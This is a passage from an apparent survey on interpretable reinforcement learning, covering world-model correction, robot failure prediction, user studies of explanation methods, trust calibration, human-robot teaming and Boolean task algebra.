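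The researchers also traced which part of the model retains a correction. For DreamerV3 in Cartpole, the ideal correction still had an average benefit of 1.22 points between steps 9 and 24. Resetting the image code to its uncorrected value one step after the edit left 1.09 points of that benefit, while resetting the memory left only 0.12. The correction enters through the image code and then persists in the memory. The researchers therefore trained an editing method on the quality of the next four predictions instead of the current one. This raised the lasting benefit in five of the nine cases, most clearly for DIAMOND in Cartpole, where it rose from 0.32 to 3.24 points. For DIAMOND in CoinRun, however, it turned a small benefit into a loss of 1.17 points.

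Changing the bridge robot's entry from 0.9 to 0.5 fixes every later plan. Editing this model's state at one moment leaves its weights unchanged, so even if the correction lasts for the whole run, the model will make the same mistake the next time the situation comes up. The scores also measure how accurate the pictures are, not whether an agent using the model would act better.

### Robot models that predict the wrong failure

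Robot engineers have begun to test policies in world models instead of on physical robots. The policy acts on images that the model generates, and the engineers watch whether it succeeds. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this method also shows how a policy fails, by comparing seven world models with two conventional simulators and a real humanoid robot.

A world model can predict the success rate correctly but misjudge how often each type of failure occurs. Suppose a policy succeeds in 25 of 50 real attempts, reaches for the wrong object in 5 and drops the right one in 20. If the model shows 25 successes, 20 wrong objects and 5 drops, its success rate is correct, but its rate for each type of failure is off by 30 percentage points. An engineer who trusted the model would work on how the robot chooses objects instead of on its grip, which causes most of the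 real failures. In one of the two simulated test suites, Zhang and colleagues found average errors of this kind of between 15.9 and 33.5 points, depending on the world model.

The models also tended to miss the conditions under which a policy stops working. Zhang and colleagues looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving a basket, that made a policy's success rate drop sharply. In the same test suite, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the size of the change.

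### Retraining a model that is too optimistic

One reason for such errors may be that robots learn mostly from successful demonstrations. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, give a simple argument. Suppose the training data contain only one action for each situation $x$, so that the action is always $a = \pi(x)$. Then for any model $f(x,a)$ that predicts the outcome from both, there is another model that ignores the action and fits the data equally well:

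$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$$

For example, if the gripper always closes when it is around a cup in the training data, a model can learn that a gripper around a cup means the cup will rise, and may predict this even when the gripper opens. The data allow such a model, but training won't necessarily produce one.

Xu and colleagues' remedy, CureWM, adds the missing actions to the world model's training data. They take a successful demonstration and alter it partway through, for instance by releasing the object too early or tilting the wrist. Some altered actions still succeed, so they run them in a simulator or on a robot to see which ones fail. They then retrain the world model on both the failures and the successes.

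Their main simulated test used 484 action sequences known to fail. Before the repair, the model gave 80% of them a value above 0.5, which Xu and colleagues count as predicting success. Across four retrained models, that share fell to between 30% and 43%. Only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations missing from the original training data, so the test was not entirely new to the models.

A model could also improve on this measure by predicting failure more often, even for attempts that succeed. Xu and colleagues therefore checked how often the model gives a randomly chosen success a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. In the retrained model they report on in most detail, this rose from 49.5%, no better than chance, to 74.3%. But the share of successes that it wrongly marked as failures also rose, from 31% to 38%. On a set of longer tasks, the original model predicted success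 for only 2.5% of failures, but it also marked 99% of successes as failures. Retraining barely changed this.

The kind of failure in the training data mattered more than the number of failures. The average gap between the values of successful and failing actions was 0.124 with 140 failures from altered demonstrations, but 0.014 with 140 failures produced by the robot's own policy. An altered demonstration matches the successful one up to the change, which may make it easier to learn what the action contributed. Xu and colleagues caution that the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing.

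They repeated the repair on a real robot arm that moves a cup. By an automatic measure of image similarity, a model retrained only on successes predicted success for 27 of 30 failing sequences, while CureWM did so for 10. People could also judge the predictions themselves, because the model produces video. Three raters who didn't know which model had made which video looked at 15 of the failures. By majority vote, they saw success in eight predictions from the model before this retraining and in none from CureWM. In one case, the earlier model showed the gripper still holding a cup that the real robot had dropped.

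Xu and colleagues found the fault by comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes, and fixed it by retraining the model on new data. Neither step required understanding the model's internal state. Unlike the edits in *RolloutFaith*, retraining changes the model's weights, so the improvement carries over to later predictions.

CureWM hasn't yet made robots better at their tasks. In the main simulated tests, robots succeeded 96.6% of the time with CureWM and 96.8% after ordinary retraining. In a simulated kitchen, one network both predicted outcomes and chose actions. Briefly retraining it on failed grasps made its predictions more sensitive to the robot's actions, but the robot then opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28. Longer training raised this to 26, but the predictions lost about two-thirds of their added sensitivity. Xu and colleagues also used the model to choose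 the most promising of several candidate actions, the most direct way for better predictions to improve behaviour, and found no statistically reliable benefit.

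## Do explanations of an agent help people work out what it is doing?

Most papers that propose a way of explaining agents never test it on people. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a 2024 survey of 74 papers in which only 16 included a user study. Existing studies also set people very different tasks, so their results are hard to compare. Towers and colleagues compared four methods on the same task, and only one beat guessing for every agent tested.

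### Naming an agent's goal

The researchers trained four neural agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Energy pills temporarily turn the ghosts blue, which lets the player eat them. One agent earned reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and blue ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every moment it stayed alive, so it learned to die quickly. The researchers included it because an engineer checking a faulty agent can't assume that the agent is doing something sensible.

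The researchers then recruited 100 people online and showed them single moments from the game, each with one explanation. Participants had to pick the agent's goal from the four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Everyone answered four questions for each of these methods:

- a video of what the agent did from a similar moment during its training
- a chart and short text giving the rewards the agent expects in each of the next 40 time steps
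- a sentence stating the agent's next action
- a heat map for the agent's next action

| Explanation | Correct answers | People with three or four right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Video from a similar moment | 53.0% | 44 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 8 |
| Heat map | 22.5% | 5 |

If all 100 people had guessed, about five would have got three or four right.

The score for expected rewards is too far above 25% to be luck, but it comes mostly from one goal. Participants identified the agent trained to die 50.5% of the time. Only that agent expected negative rewards, so anyone who noticed the minus signs could identify it. For the other three goals, participants averaged about 30%. They also did well with the next-action sentence for one goal, staying alive, at 46.5%. But a sentence such as "the agent moves left" is compatible with all four goals. Participants chose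 "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers about these sentences, so they were often right about that agent simply because they favored that answer.

The video did best, with accuracy from 40.5% for the dot eater to 69.3% for the agent that hunted pills and ghosts. It is also the method closest to watching the agent play, but no group watched ordinary footage, so the study can't show whether picking a similar moment from training helps. A goal becomes visible over many moves, but the other three methods gave people a still image or some text.

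The heat maps seem to have misled people. For each of the four goals, the most popular answer was wrong. For example, participants most often thought the agent trained to die was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and neural networks disagree about which objects matter for a goal. As with the opponent's paddle in Pong, a heat map also doesn't show how an object matters. If a ghost lights up, the agent could be chasing it, fleeing from it or about to run into it. Still, this result is weaker evidence than it looks, because if participants had guessed blindly, the most popular answer would have been wrong for all four goals about a third of the time.

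Towers and colleagues have debugging in mind, but this test is a problematic way to judge debugging methods because the correct answer is always the reward that the agent was trained on. The Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle was trained to win points, so "win points" would count as correct. An explanation that exposed the shortcut might lead people to a different answer and get a lower score.

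### Confident and wrong

After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Combining the two lowest and the two highest ratings gives these shares of correct answers:

| Explanation | Low confidence | Neutral | High confidence | Answers with high confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Video from a similar moment | 38% | 49% | 57% | 271 of 400 |
| Expected rewards | 35% | 33% | 37% | 180 of 400 |
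| Next action in words | 33% | 29% | 28% | 220 of 400 |
| Heat map | 18% | 25% | 24% | 188 of 400 |

Accuracy rose steadily with confidence only when people had the video. With the next-action sentence, people were confident in more than half of their answers, but only 28% of those answers were right. Of the 48 answers they were "very confident" about, only 20.8% were right.

Participants also rated how well they understood the agent's goal from each kind of explanation. The video got 3.56 out of 5 and the next-action sentence 3.50, although participants' accuracy with the two differed by 24 percentage points. The chart of expected rewards got the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding, but came second in accuracy. Many user studies report only such ratings, and here ranking the methods by them would have given the wrong order for accuracy.

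Ratings and accuracy sometimes agree. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested explanations of how several agents divide tasks. Participants answered more prediction questions correctly with the new explanations than with a simpler kind, and also rated them higher. But the ratings alone could not have shown that the new explanations improved accuracy.

The survey itself may have caused some of the participants' errors in the Ms. Pac-Man study. Several participants said that the instructions or explanations confused them, and the median participant finished all 16 questions and the ratings in 14 minutes. Each part began with comprehension questions, but there were no later checks that people were still paying attention. These weaknesses could have lowered all four scores, but they don't easily explain why the video did so much better, since the same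 people saw every method in random order.

### Describing an agent and predicting its moves

An earlier experiment showed that an explanation can improve one kind of understanding and not another. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 people who had never taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which a tank must attack one of four objects each turn. The tank gains points for harming enemies and loses them when it or its allies are harmed.

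The agent's value function had six parts, one for each type of reward, such as "enemy fort destroyed" or "friendly fort damaged". A separate neural network estimated each part, and the agent added them up to compare its options:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $c$ is a type of reward. Suppose attacking an enemy fort is worth +120 for destroying it and −50 for later damage to allies, a total of 70. Attacking a tank is worth +40 and −5, a total of 35. A person who sees only the totals learns that the agent will attack the fort. With a bar for each part, the person can also see that the agent chooses the fort even though it expects more harm to its allies than from attacking the tank.

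One group saw these bars, another saw heat maps, a third saw both and a control group saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation assigned to their group. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions for accuracy.

Only the group with both bars and heat maps gave significantly better descriptions than the control group. Taken together, the participants who saw the bars, with or without heat maps, also did better than those who did not. The same comparison for heat maps was inconclusive.

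The bars helped a few participants notice a real fault. During training, the agent sometimes attacked its own side at random to explore, and its value estimates still included the resulting penalties after training ended. It therefore predicted that it would lose points for harming allies even when it was about to attack an enemy. All eight participants who pointed this out had seen the bars. They were a small share of those who saw the bars, but they had no AI training and nobody had told them to look for a fault.

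The effect of explanations on predictions depended on the situation. At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, which left little room for improvement. At three others, the group with both kinds of explanation, bars and heat maps, had the lowest accuracy and the control group the highest. At one of these, a control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. People in the group with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen and ended up rejecting the simple answer. This group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined.

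So the people who described the agent best were sometimes the worst at predicting its actions. Anderson and colleagues found no sign that any group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, although a longer session might have given people time to get used to the extra information.

### Choosing between agents

Some methods show what would have made the agent act differently, as the reverse world model did in the kitchen study. Suppose Pac-Man takes a detour to a pill when a ghost is near the direct route. If the agent goes straight to the pill when shown the same picture with the ghost removed, the ghost was probably the reason for the detour.

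*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) generates such pictures with a neural network of the kind that can turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. Here the network learns to turn screens where the agent goes left, for example, into screens where it goes right, while changing as little as possible.

They tested the pictures with three Pac-Man agents, one trained on the normal game score, one on eating power pills and one on staying alive. Participants saw five typical moments from each agent's play and picked the objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. The control group, which saw no altered pictures, picked the right object for an average of 0.8 of the three agents, compared with 1.18 for people who saw pictures from an older method and 1.65 for people who saw the new pictures.

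Participants then chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score as many points as possible or to survive as long as possible. Neither kind of picture made a significant difference on this task. Huber and colleagues explain that this choice requires knowing the game as well as the agent. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can score more by eating blue ghosts, which are worth a lot of points.

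Two details make the gain in understanding less certain. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group, but exclusions left only 23 in the group with the new pictures and removed no one from the control group. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the pictures, which couldn't apply to the control group, so the people left in the picture group may have been more diligent on average. The pictures were also often wrong. When the researchers fed them back to the Pac-Man agents, the agents switched to the intended action in only 46% to 59% of cases. Perhaps people learned which objects mattered by noticing what the pictures tended to change, even when a given picture was wrong.

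In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) try to avoid impossible or misleading pictures. Their method searches through sequences of actions from the current state until it finds a state in which the agent would make the other choice. It favours states that the agent can reach quickly, reliably and by actions it is likely to take. They compared this with Huber and colleagues' method in a small grid world where an agent has to get around trees and walls into position to shoot a dragon. They analysed data from 121 people, all of whom received explanations.

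Participants studied ten moments with explanations, then predicted the agent's action in ten new moments without them. They did this for two agents, one that took longer routes to keep costs low and one that chopped through walls to finish quickly. Their predictions were right 76% of the time with the new explanation method and 71% with the older one, a small but statistically significant difference. They then had to say which agent they would use if cost mattered most, and which if speed did. Although they had predicted about three-quarters of the actions correctly, they chose the right agent only 53% of the time with the new method and 59% with the older one, where guessing would give 50%.

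### Finding a planted fault

To debug an agent, people also have to work out when it goes wrong. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) tested this in *ASQ-IT* with a tool for querying an agent on a simulated motorway. Users choose a start, an end and a condition from menus, for example "starts in lane 1 behind a car, ends in lane 4, stays behind a car throughout". The software translates this into a logical formula and retrieves recorded clips that satisfy it.

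For the main task, the researchers built an agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. From then on, it tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students tried to identify this trigger, eight with the query tool and five with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects important moments and shows them as a fixed series of videos. An exact answer earned three points, several guesses that included the exact trigger earned two, and a partly correct answer earned one.

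| | Query tool (8 people) | Fixed videos (5 people) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average score after two example clips | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| People whose first guesses included the trigger | 2 | 4 |
| People whose final answer was the trigger | 4 | 1 |

People with the query tool made worse initial guesses but gave better final answers. The tool seems to have helped them test their ideas. One participant suspected the trigger, asked for clips of it, and then for clips with the car in other lanes to see whether the fault went away. People with fixed videos had to wait for a relevant clip to turn up, and three of the five replaced the correct answer with a vaguer one.

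With so few people, this is only a hint. The final question allowed just one guess, so anyone with two points had to move up or down. The first author interviewed every participant and knew which tool each was using. The fault also suited the tool unusually well, because "lane 2" and "above" were both options in its menus. The menus had no entry for speed, so a fault that depended on another car's speed would have been much harder to find.

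### Why success at one task doesn't carry over

Predicting an agent's actions and identifying its goal require different knowledge. Anyone who has watched the corridor robot for a minute can predict that it will go right, without knowing whether it is heading for the charger or for the bright window behind it. Knowing an agent's goal isn't enough to predict its actions. The delivery robot's goal is to cross the river at the lowest cost, but whether it takes the bridge depends on the success rate in its world model. Like someone watching the corridor robot, Gajcin and Dusparic's participants had learned what the agents did at each spot but not what the two agents were trying to save.

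*CausalXRL* (2026) asks people to predict an agent's plan in a strategy game, not just its next move. They choose from eight plans, such as responding to an enemy's heavy units by building a barracks and then ranged units. Someone who knows the game well could choose correctly without understanding the agent.

To find a fault, a person has to know what the agent should have done as well as what it did. In Singh and colleagues' virtual kitchen study, the researchers helped by showing people which moment had gone wrong. In the motorway study, participants were told that the agent was trying to crash and had to find out when. An engineer with a newly trained agent usually has neither kind of help. Choosing between agents depends most on knowledge of the environment, because people have to judge how each strategy will turn out, and they can't learn that from an explanation of the agent alone.

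A study finding that an explanation improves people's predictions is therefore weak evidence that the explanation would help with debugging. Conversely, the heat maps did badly at revealing goals, but they might still help someone check whether an agent responds to a particular object at all. Anderson and colleagues' heat maps seemed to help some people notice that the tank behaved differently when it was close to being destroyed. Ten of the 15 participants who mentioned this had seen the maps.

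### What this means for agents built to be read

Most of these studies test post hoc explanations of neural agents. Such an explanation fails either because it doesn't match how the agent chose or because people can't use it. A decision tree that picks the actions itself avoids only the first problem. For example, the finding that the pictures changed the agent's action only half the time is little evidence of how well people would use an accurate tree.

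Anderson and colleagues' reward bars are an intermediate case. Neural networks produce the numbers that the bars display, but the agent chooses by adding up those same numbers, so the bars can't misrepresent that step. Huber and colleagues compare their results with two earlier studies with a similar task. Participants with reward bars reached 60% of the maximum score, while participants with heat maps reached 37% and did no better than people without them. This fits the idea that people do better with an explanation taken directly from the agent's calculation, but the studies used different participants and agents. In the tank game, people were overwhelmed when they had heat maps to read as well as bars, even though the bars were accurate.

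Silva and colleagues tested policies that people can read directly. They gave 15 people three policies for cart pole: a decision tree, a list of rules and a small neural network. For each policy, participants worked out by hand what it would do in five situations. They finished significantly faster with the tree and the rules than with the network, and rated both easier to understand and use.

The network was simplified, with its weights reduced to make the arithmetic easier. When participants saw the full version afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The comparison therefore favoured the network, which still did worse. But Silva and colleagues report times and ratings, not how many answers were right. The missing accuracy figures matter because people in the Ms. Pac-Man study were often confident and wrong.

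Even perfect accuracy would show only that the policies are simulatable, since participants could follow the steps without understanding the policy, as in *ReShap*. Nobody asked them what the policy was for, where it would fail or whether they would prefer it to another one. Researchers could easily adapt Towers and colleagues' test to measure whether people understand a policy's goal. They could distil the four Ms. Pac-Man agents into trees with named inputs, give people either the tree or a video of it playing, and compare how often each group names the right goal.

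## Does interpretability lead people to trust agents that deserve it?

More trust in an agent is a benefit only if the agent deserves it, and an explanation can raise people's trust without helping them judge whether it does. In Singh and colleagues' virtual kitchen, for example, the higher trust ratings came from people who had just watched the agent go wrong.

### Relying on an agent at the right moments

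Trust is calibrated when people's reliance on an agent matches its reliability. Liking is different, because a person can find a robot pleasant and still refuse to rely on it. Confidence is a belief, and in the Ms. Pac-Man study it was often unrelated to accuracy. Compliance means doing what an agent suggests, which is good only when the suggestion is good.

Lipton points out that if trust were only confidence that a model performs well, an accurate model would be trustworthy without being interpretable. He also considers defining trust as a willingness to hand over control. In that case, it matters which examples a model gets right, not just how many. If it fails on examples that people find easy, it may be better to keep a person in charge.

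Suppose the delivery robot is due to make 100 trips. It would get across the river on 80 of them and fall in on 20. Before each trip, its owner either sends the robot or carries the parcel herself. She then receives a neat printout of the robot's program, which makes her trust it more. The table shows her choices before and after the printout:

| | Robot would get across (80 trips) | Robot would fall in (20 trips) |
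|---|---:|---:|
| Owner sends the robot | 60 → 76 | 5 → 18 |
| Owner carries the parcel | 20 → 4 | 15 → 2 |

Sending the robot when it would fall is *over-reliance*, and carrying a parcel that the robot would have delivered is *under-reliance*. The owner used to rely on the robot for 65 trips and now relies on it for 94. If carrying a parcel counts as 1 penalty point and a fall counts as 10, her total rises from 85 to 186. If a fall counts as only 2, the total drops from 45 to 42, so extra trust helps when mistakes do little harm. With perfectly calibrated trust, she would carry only the 20 parcels that the robot would drop in the river, for a total of 20 points.

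*Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people who received advice from an AI system sometimes relied on it too much and sometimes too little. When a person's first decision differed from the AI's, over-reliance was highest among people who had rated their trust at 9 or 10, and under-reliance was highest among those who had rated it below 5. These are correlations, but they suggest that raising everyone's trust would reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance.

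### A reason to distrust

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and the decision may be to distrust the model. For example, the Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle scored well, but anyone who understood its decision tree should have trusted it less. A study that counted higher trust as success would have treated that lower trust as a failure of interpretability.

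Distrust can be misplaced too. Rudin and colleagues discuss COMPAS, a secret formula that predicts who will reoffend and influences bail and sentencing decisions in the United States. According to them, the news organisation ProPublica saw that race was important in an approximation of COMPAS and wrongly assumed that it was important in COMPAS itself. They add that it is still unclear how the real formula depends on race. People could have checked this if the formula had been readable.

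They don't think every model needs to be interpretable. It's probably unnecessary when the stakes are low, or when a person can check or change the decision afterwards. By that standard, a readable policy matters more for a robot on a bridge than for an agent that plays Pong.

*Trust in AI* (2022) argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. It cites research in which people gave transparent models more control than opaque ones even when the transparent models performed worse. This raises the question of whether people use a readable model to decide how far to trust it or simply find it reassuring. It doesn't refute Rudin and colleagues, whose principle concerns what a readable model makes possible.

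### Readable predictions of apartment prices

The largest test comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. In most of the experiments, the model used either two features or eight. Everyone who had a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

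The two-feature model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. This works well for ordinary apartments, but the model doesn't use the number of bedrooms, so it values a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. The researchers included a few such apartments to see whether people would correct the model.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature version, although copying its predictions would have made them more accurate. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula corrected the model less than people who didn't. People with the two-feature formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than people with the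 opaque version, but their estimates didn't reflect this. When the researchers repeated the experiment with prices closer to the US median, they got the same results except for the difference in confidence.

In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they heard about the model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers calculated the *weight of advice*:

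$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the final estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People again gave about the same weight to the short formula and the opaque eight-feature model, but this time those who saw a formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

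Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula's numbers distracted people from the odd apartments, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who got no warning again corrected the model less when they saw the formula, but this difference essentially disappeared among those who were warned.

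The researchers had read the model and seen that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they chose the unusual apartments to expose that flaw. The formula helped people who knew the model and were looking for a flaw, but not people who were busy estimating prices.

These participants saw the real formula, so an inaccurate explanation can't have caused their mistakes. A decision tree that controls an agent could distract people in the same way. The remedies might also work for agents. A supervisor could decide what the agent should do before seeing its choice, and software could flag unusual situations. But the effects may be much larger or smaller for agents, because the participants were laypeople judging one apartment at a time, whereas a supervisor has to judge a stream of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next.

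### Understanding an agent and picking the safer one

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) recruited 270 people for *xSRL*'s user studies of trust in reinforcement learning agents. The agents had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker sometimes forced them to take bad actions. Some agents had protection, such as a second, safety-trained policy that took over in risky states.

xSRL is a post hoc method that draws an agent's behaviour as a graph. Each node is a group of similar situations, and arrows show the actions that lead from one to another. Two numbers estimate the future reward and the risk of a safety violation. Participants saw the numbers alone, an older kind of graph without them, or xSRL's combination of both.

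Shefin and colleagues say that these studies assess trust, but most of the questions test understanding. Participants had to say what the agent would probably do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely:

| Explanation | Correct, unprotected agents | Correct, protected agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Numbers alone | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph alone | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Both | 60.4% | 77.4% |

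Someone could answer all three questions correctly and still rely on the agent too much or too little.

The last question comes closer to measuring calibrated trust because participants had to choose the safer of two agents, one protected and one unprotected. Across three kinds of protection, an average of 70% chose correctly when shown the numbers, 84% when shown the graph and 81% when shown both. But participants had also watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed under attack and the protected one succeeded. No group saw only the videos, so the explanations may have contributed little to these choices.

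It isn't clear that people should trust the explanations either. xSRL's graphs predicted the protected agents' actions correctly only about a third of the time, even though people answered more questions correctly about those agents than about any others.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies on decisions made with AI, lists ways to measure reliance, including over-reliance, under-reliance, the weight of advice and how often people switch to the AI's answer. Few recent studies seem to apply such measures to reinforcement learning agents. *Adjust for Trust* measures reliance, but on advice about separate decisions. To measure reliance on agents, researchers could let people take over the controls whenever they like, then count how often each of the four outcomes in the delivery robot's table occurs with and without a readable policy.

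### Building a house with a robot

People who work alongside an agent have their own job to do, and reading the agent's policy takes time away from it. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested this in Minecraft, with a robot that gathers and crafts materials while a person builds a house. The researchers wrote the robot's policy by hand, rather than training it with reinforcement learning, as decision trees with four leaves each. One tree inferred what the person was doing, and another used this to choose the robot's action.

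In the first of two experiments, 48 people watched the game with no explanation, with a short phrase giving the trees' current outputs, or with the trees themselves. The game stopped every two minutes so they could answer questions. Both the phrase and the trees helped people understand the robot's current decision, but only the trees made them significantly better than people with no explanation at predicting what it would do next.

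In the second experiment, 30 other people built a house with the robot. All had played Minecraft before, but the researchers called the 13 slower builders novices and the 17 faster ones experts. Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the trees didn't help them. Experts took longer with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the robot's guess about what they were doing than when it showed only how the robot chose its actions.

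Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts already knew roughly what the robot would do, so reading about it only took up their time. These groups are small, and the researchers separated novices from experts after seeing how fast each person built a house alone, so the difference needs confirming.

Participants rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see its trees. When the display showed only how the robot chose its actions, they also trusted it more with the tree than with no explanation. Participants had been told they would meet three different robots, but it was the same one every time, so its reliability can't explain the higher ratings. Perhaps people had trusted a helpful robot too little and the tree corrected this, but we can't tell from this experiment. To find out, the researchers would have needed to make the robot sometimes unhelpful and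 see whether people noticed when to ignore it.

### Editing a teammate's policy

If people can't change a robot's rules, those who doubt the rules can only work around them. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) therefore let people edit their teammate in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*. They used a version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soups. In the divided kitchen, a barrier forces the cooks to pass each other items. In the open kitchen, they can work separately, but they can earn more by sharing ingredients to make mixed soups.

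The researchers trained decision trees for both kitchens by reinforcement learning. The trees started with 256 leaves, and an algorithm then removed branches that the agent could never reach, leaving two leaves for the divided kitchen and three for the open one. The trees test yes-or-no facts, such as what each cook is holding, and choose whole errands, such as "get an onion". Each leaf gives a probability for every errand.

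Fifty people took part, ten with each kind of teammate. They played four rounds in each kitchen and aimed for the highest score in the last round. The table shows which groups improved significantly over the four rounds in the open kitchen, but no group did in the divided kitchen.

| Teammate | Person sees its policy | Policy can change between rounds | Team improved, open kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
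| Tree that the person edits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tree that retrains for five minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed tree, visible | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed tree, hidden | No | No | No |
| Fixed neural network | No | No | No |

Seeing the fixed tree brought no measurable gain over having the same tree hidden. In the open kitchen, people who could edit the tree scored significantly higher in the last round than people who could only look at it. But no group had a hidden policy that changed between rounds, so the improvement may have come from the changes themselves rather than from people being able to read the policy.

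The opaque neural teammate did best overall. In the divided kitchen, people's best scores with it were significantly higher than with any of the trees. Several people who edited their tree, though, beat the neural group's best score in the third or fourth round. In the open kitchen, the neural teammate's advantage over the edited tree was not statistically significant. Paleja and colleagues plot the human teams' scores but don't print the averages.

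The comparison favored the neural agents because the trees were weaker to begin with. With the simulated partners from their training, the neural agents averaged 403 points in the divided kitchen and 295 in the open one, while the trees averaged 315 and 171. Two simple hand-written programs earned 408 points in the open kitchen by sharing ingredients, well above both the neural agents and the human teams.

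In the open kitchen, people trusted the neural teammate more than the hidden tree or the retrained tree. Participants generally rated agents that scored higher more favorably, so their trust partly followed performance. They could judge an agent's performance by playing with it, without reading its policy, which fits the emphasis on interaction in *Trust in AI*. But these ratings compare whole agents, and don't show whether people knew when to rely on the agent they were playing with.

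The benefits of a readable teammate also depended on the person. In the open kitchen, people familiar with decision trees improved more over the four rounds. Some participants found the editing tool easy to use and others found it poor, even though most were students with an engineering background and their starting trees had only two or three leaves. Paleja and colleagues expect more complex tasks to need larger trees, which people may take longer to understand.

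## Do interpretable skills combine better than opaque ones?

People could edit the decision trees in Paleja and colleagues' cooking game without knowing which steps take the cook to the onions. They only had to know when the cook can start the skill "get an onion" and that it ends with the cook holding an onion.

A skill can therefore be readable in two senses. Its interior is readable if a person can follow how it chooses each action, as with a short decision tree. Its interface is meaningful if people know what the skill needs before it starts and what it achieves, even if they can't follow how it chooses its actions. A neural network labelled "opens the drawer if the handle is within reach" has a meaningful interface but an opaque interior, while a short formula over unnamed inputs has a readable interior but no meaningful interface. A short program with named inputs can have both, which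 is one attraction of building world models out of many small programs.

Surveys don't always distinguish skills that combine well from interpretable ones. Saulières lists Boolean task algebra, a method for combining tasks with "and", "or" and "not", among the policies whose form makes them interpretable, even though its parts can be opaque neural networks.

### "Blue and not square"

*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) introduced a method that lets an agent learn a few tasks, such as "collect blue objects", and then perform any logical combination of them without further training.

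Ordinary value functions don't allow this. Suppose an agent is in a room with a blue square 2 steps away, a blue circle 3 steps away, a red square 4 steps away and a red circle 5 steps away. Each step reduces the total reward by 0.1. Picking up any object ends the episode, and earns 1 if the object is wanted and 0 otherwise. For both "collect blue" and "collect squares", the best choice is the blue square, so the agent's position is worth 0.8 in both tasks. The agent can't work out from these two values what the blue circle is worth, so it can't use them to find the best blue object that isn't square.

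Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore store a separate value for every goal. They write $\bar{Q}(s,g,a)$ for the return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then heads for goal $g$. During training, the agent gets a large penalty if it ends up at a different goal from the one it was heading for, so it learns the way to every object, wanted or not. For tasks $A$ and $B$, the rules for combining values are:

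$$\bar{Q}_{A \text{ or } B} = \max(\bar{Q}_A, \bar{Q}_B), \qquad \bar{Q}_{A \text{ and } B} = \min(\bar{Q}_A, \bar{Q}_B)$$

$$\bar{Q}_{\text{not } A} = \bar{Q}_{\text{all}} + \bar{Q}_{\text{none}} - \bar{Q}_A$$

Here "all" is the task in which every goal is wanted, which gives the highest possible values, and "none" is the task in which no goal is wanted, which gives the lowest. In the room with four objects, the best route to each one has these values:

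| Object | Blue | Square | All | None | Not square | Blue and not square |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blue square | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Blue circle | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Red square | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Red circle | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

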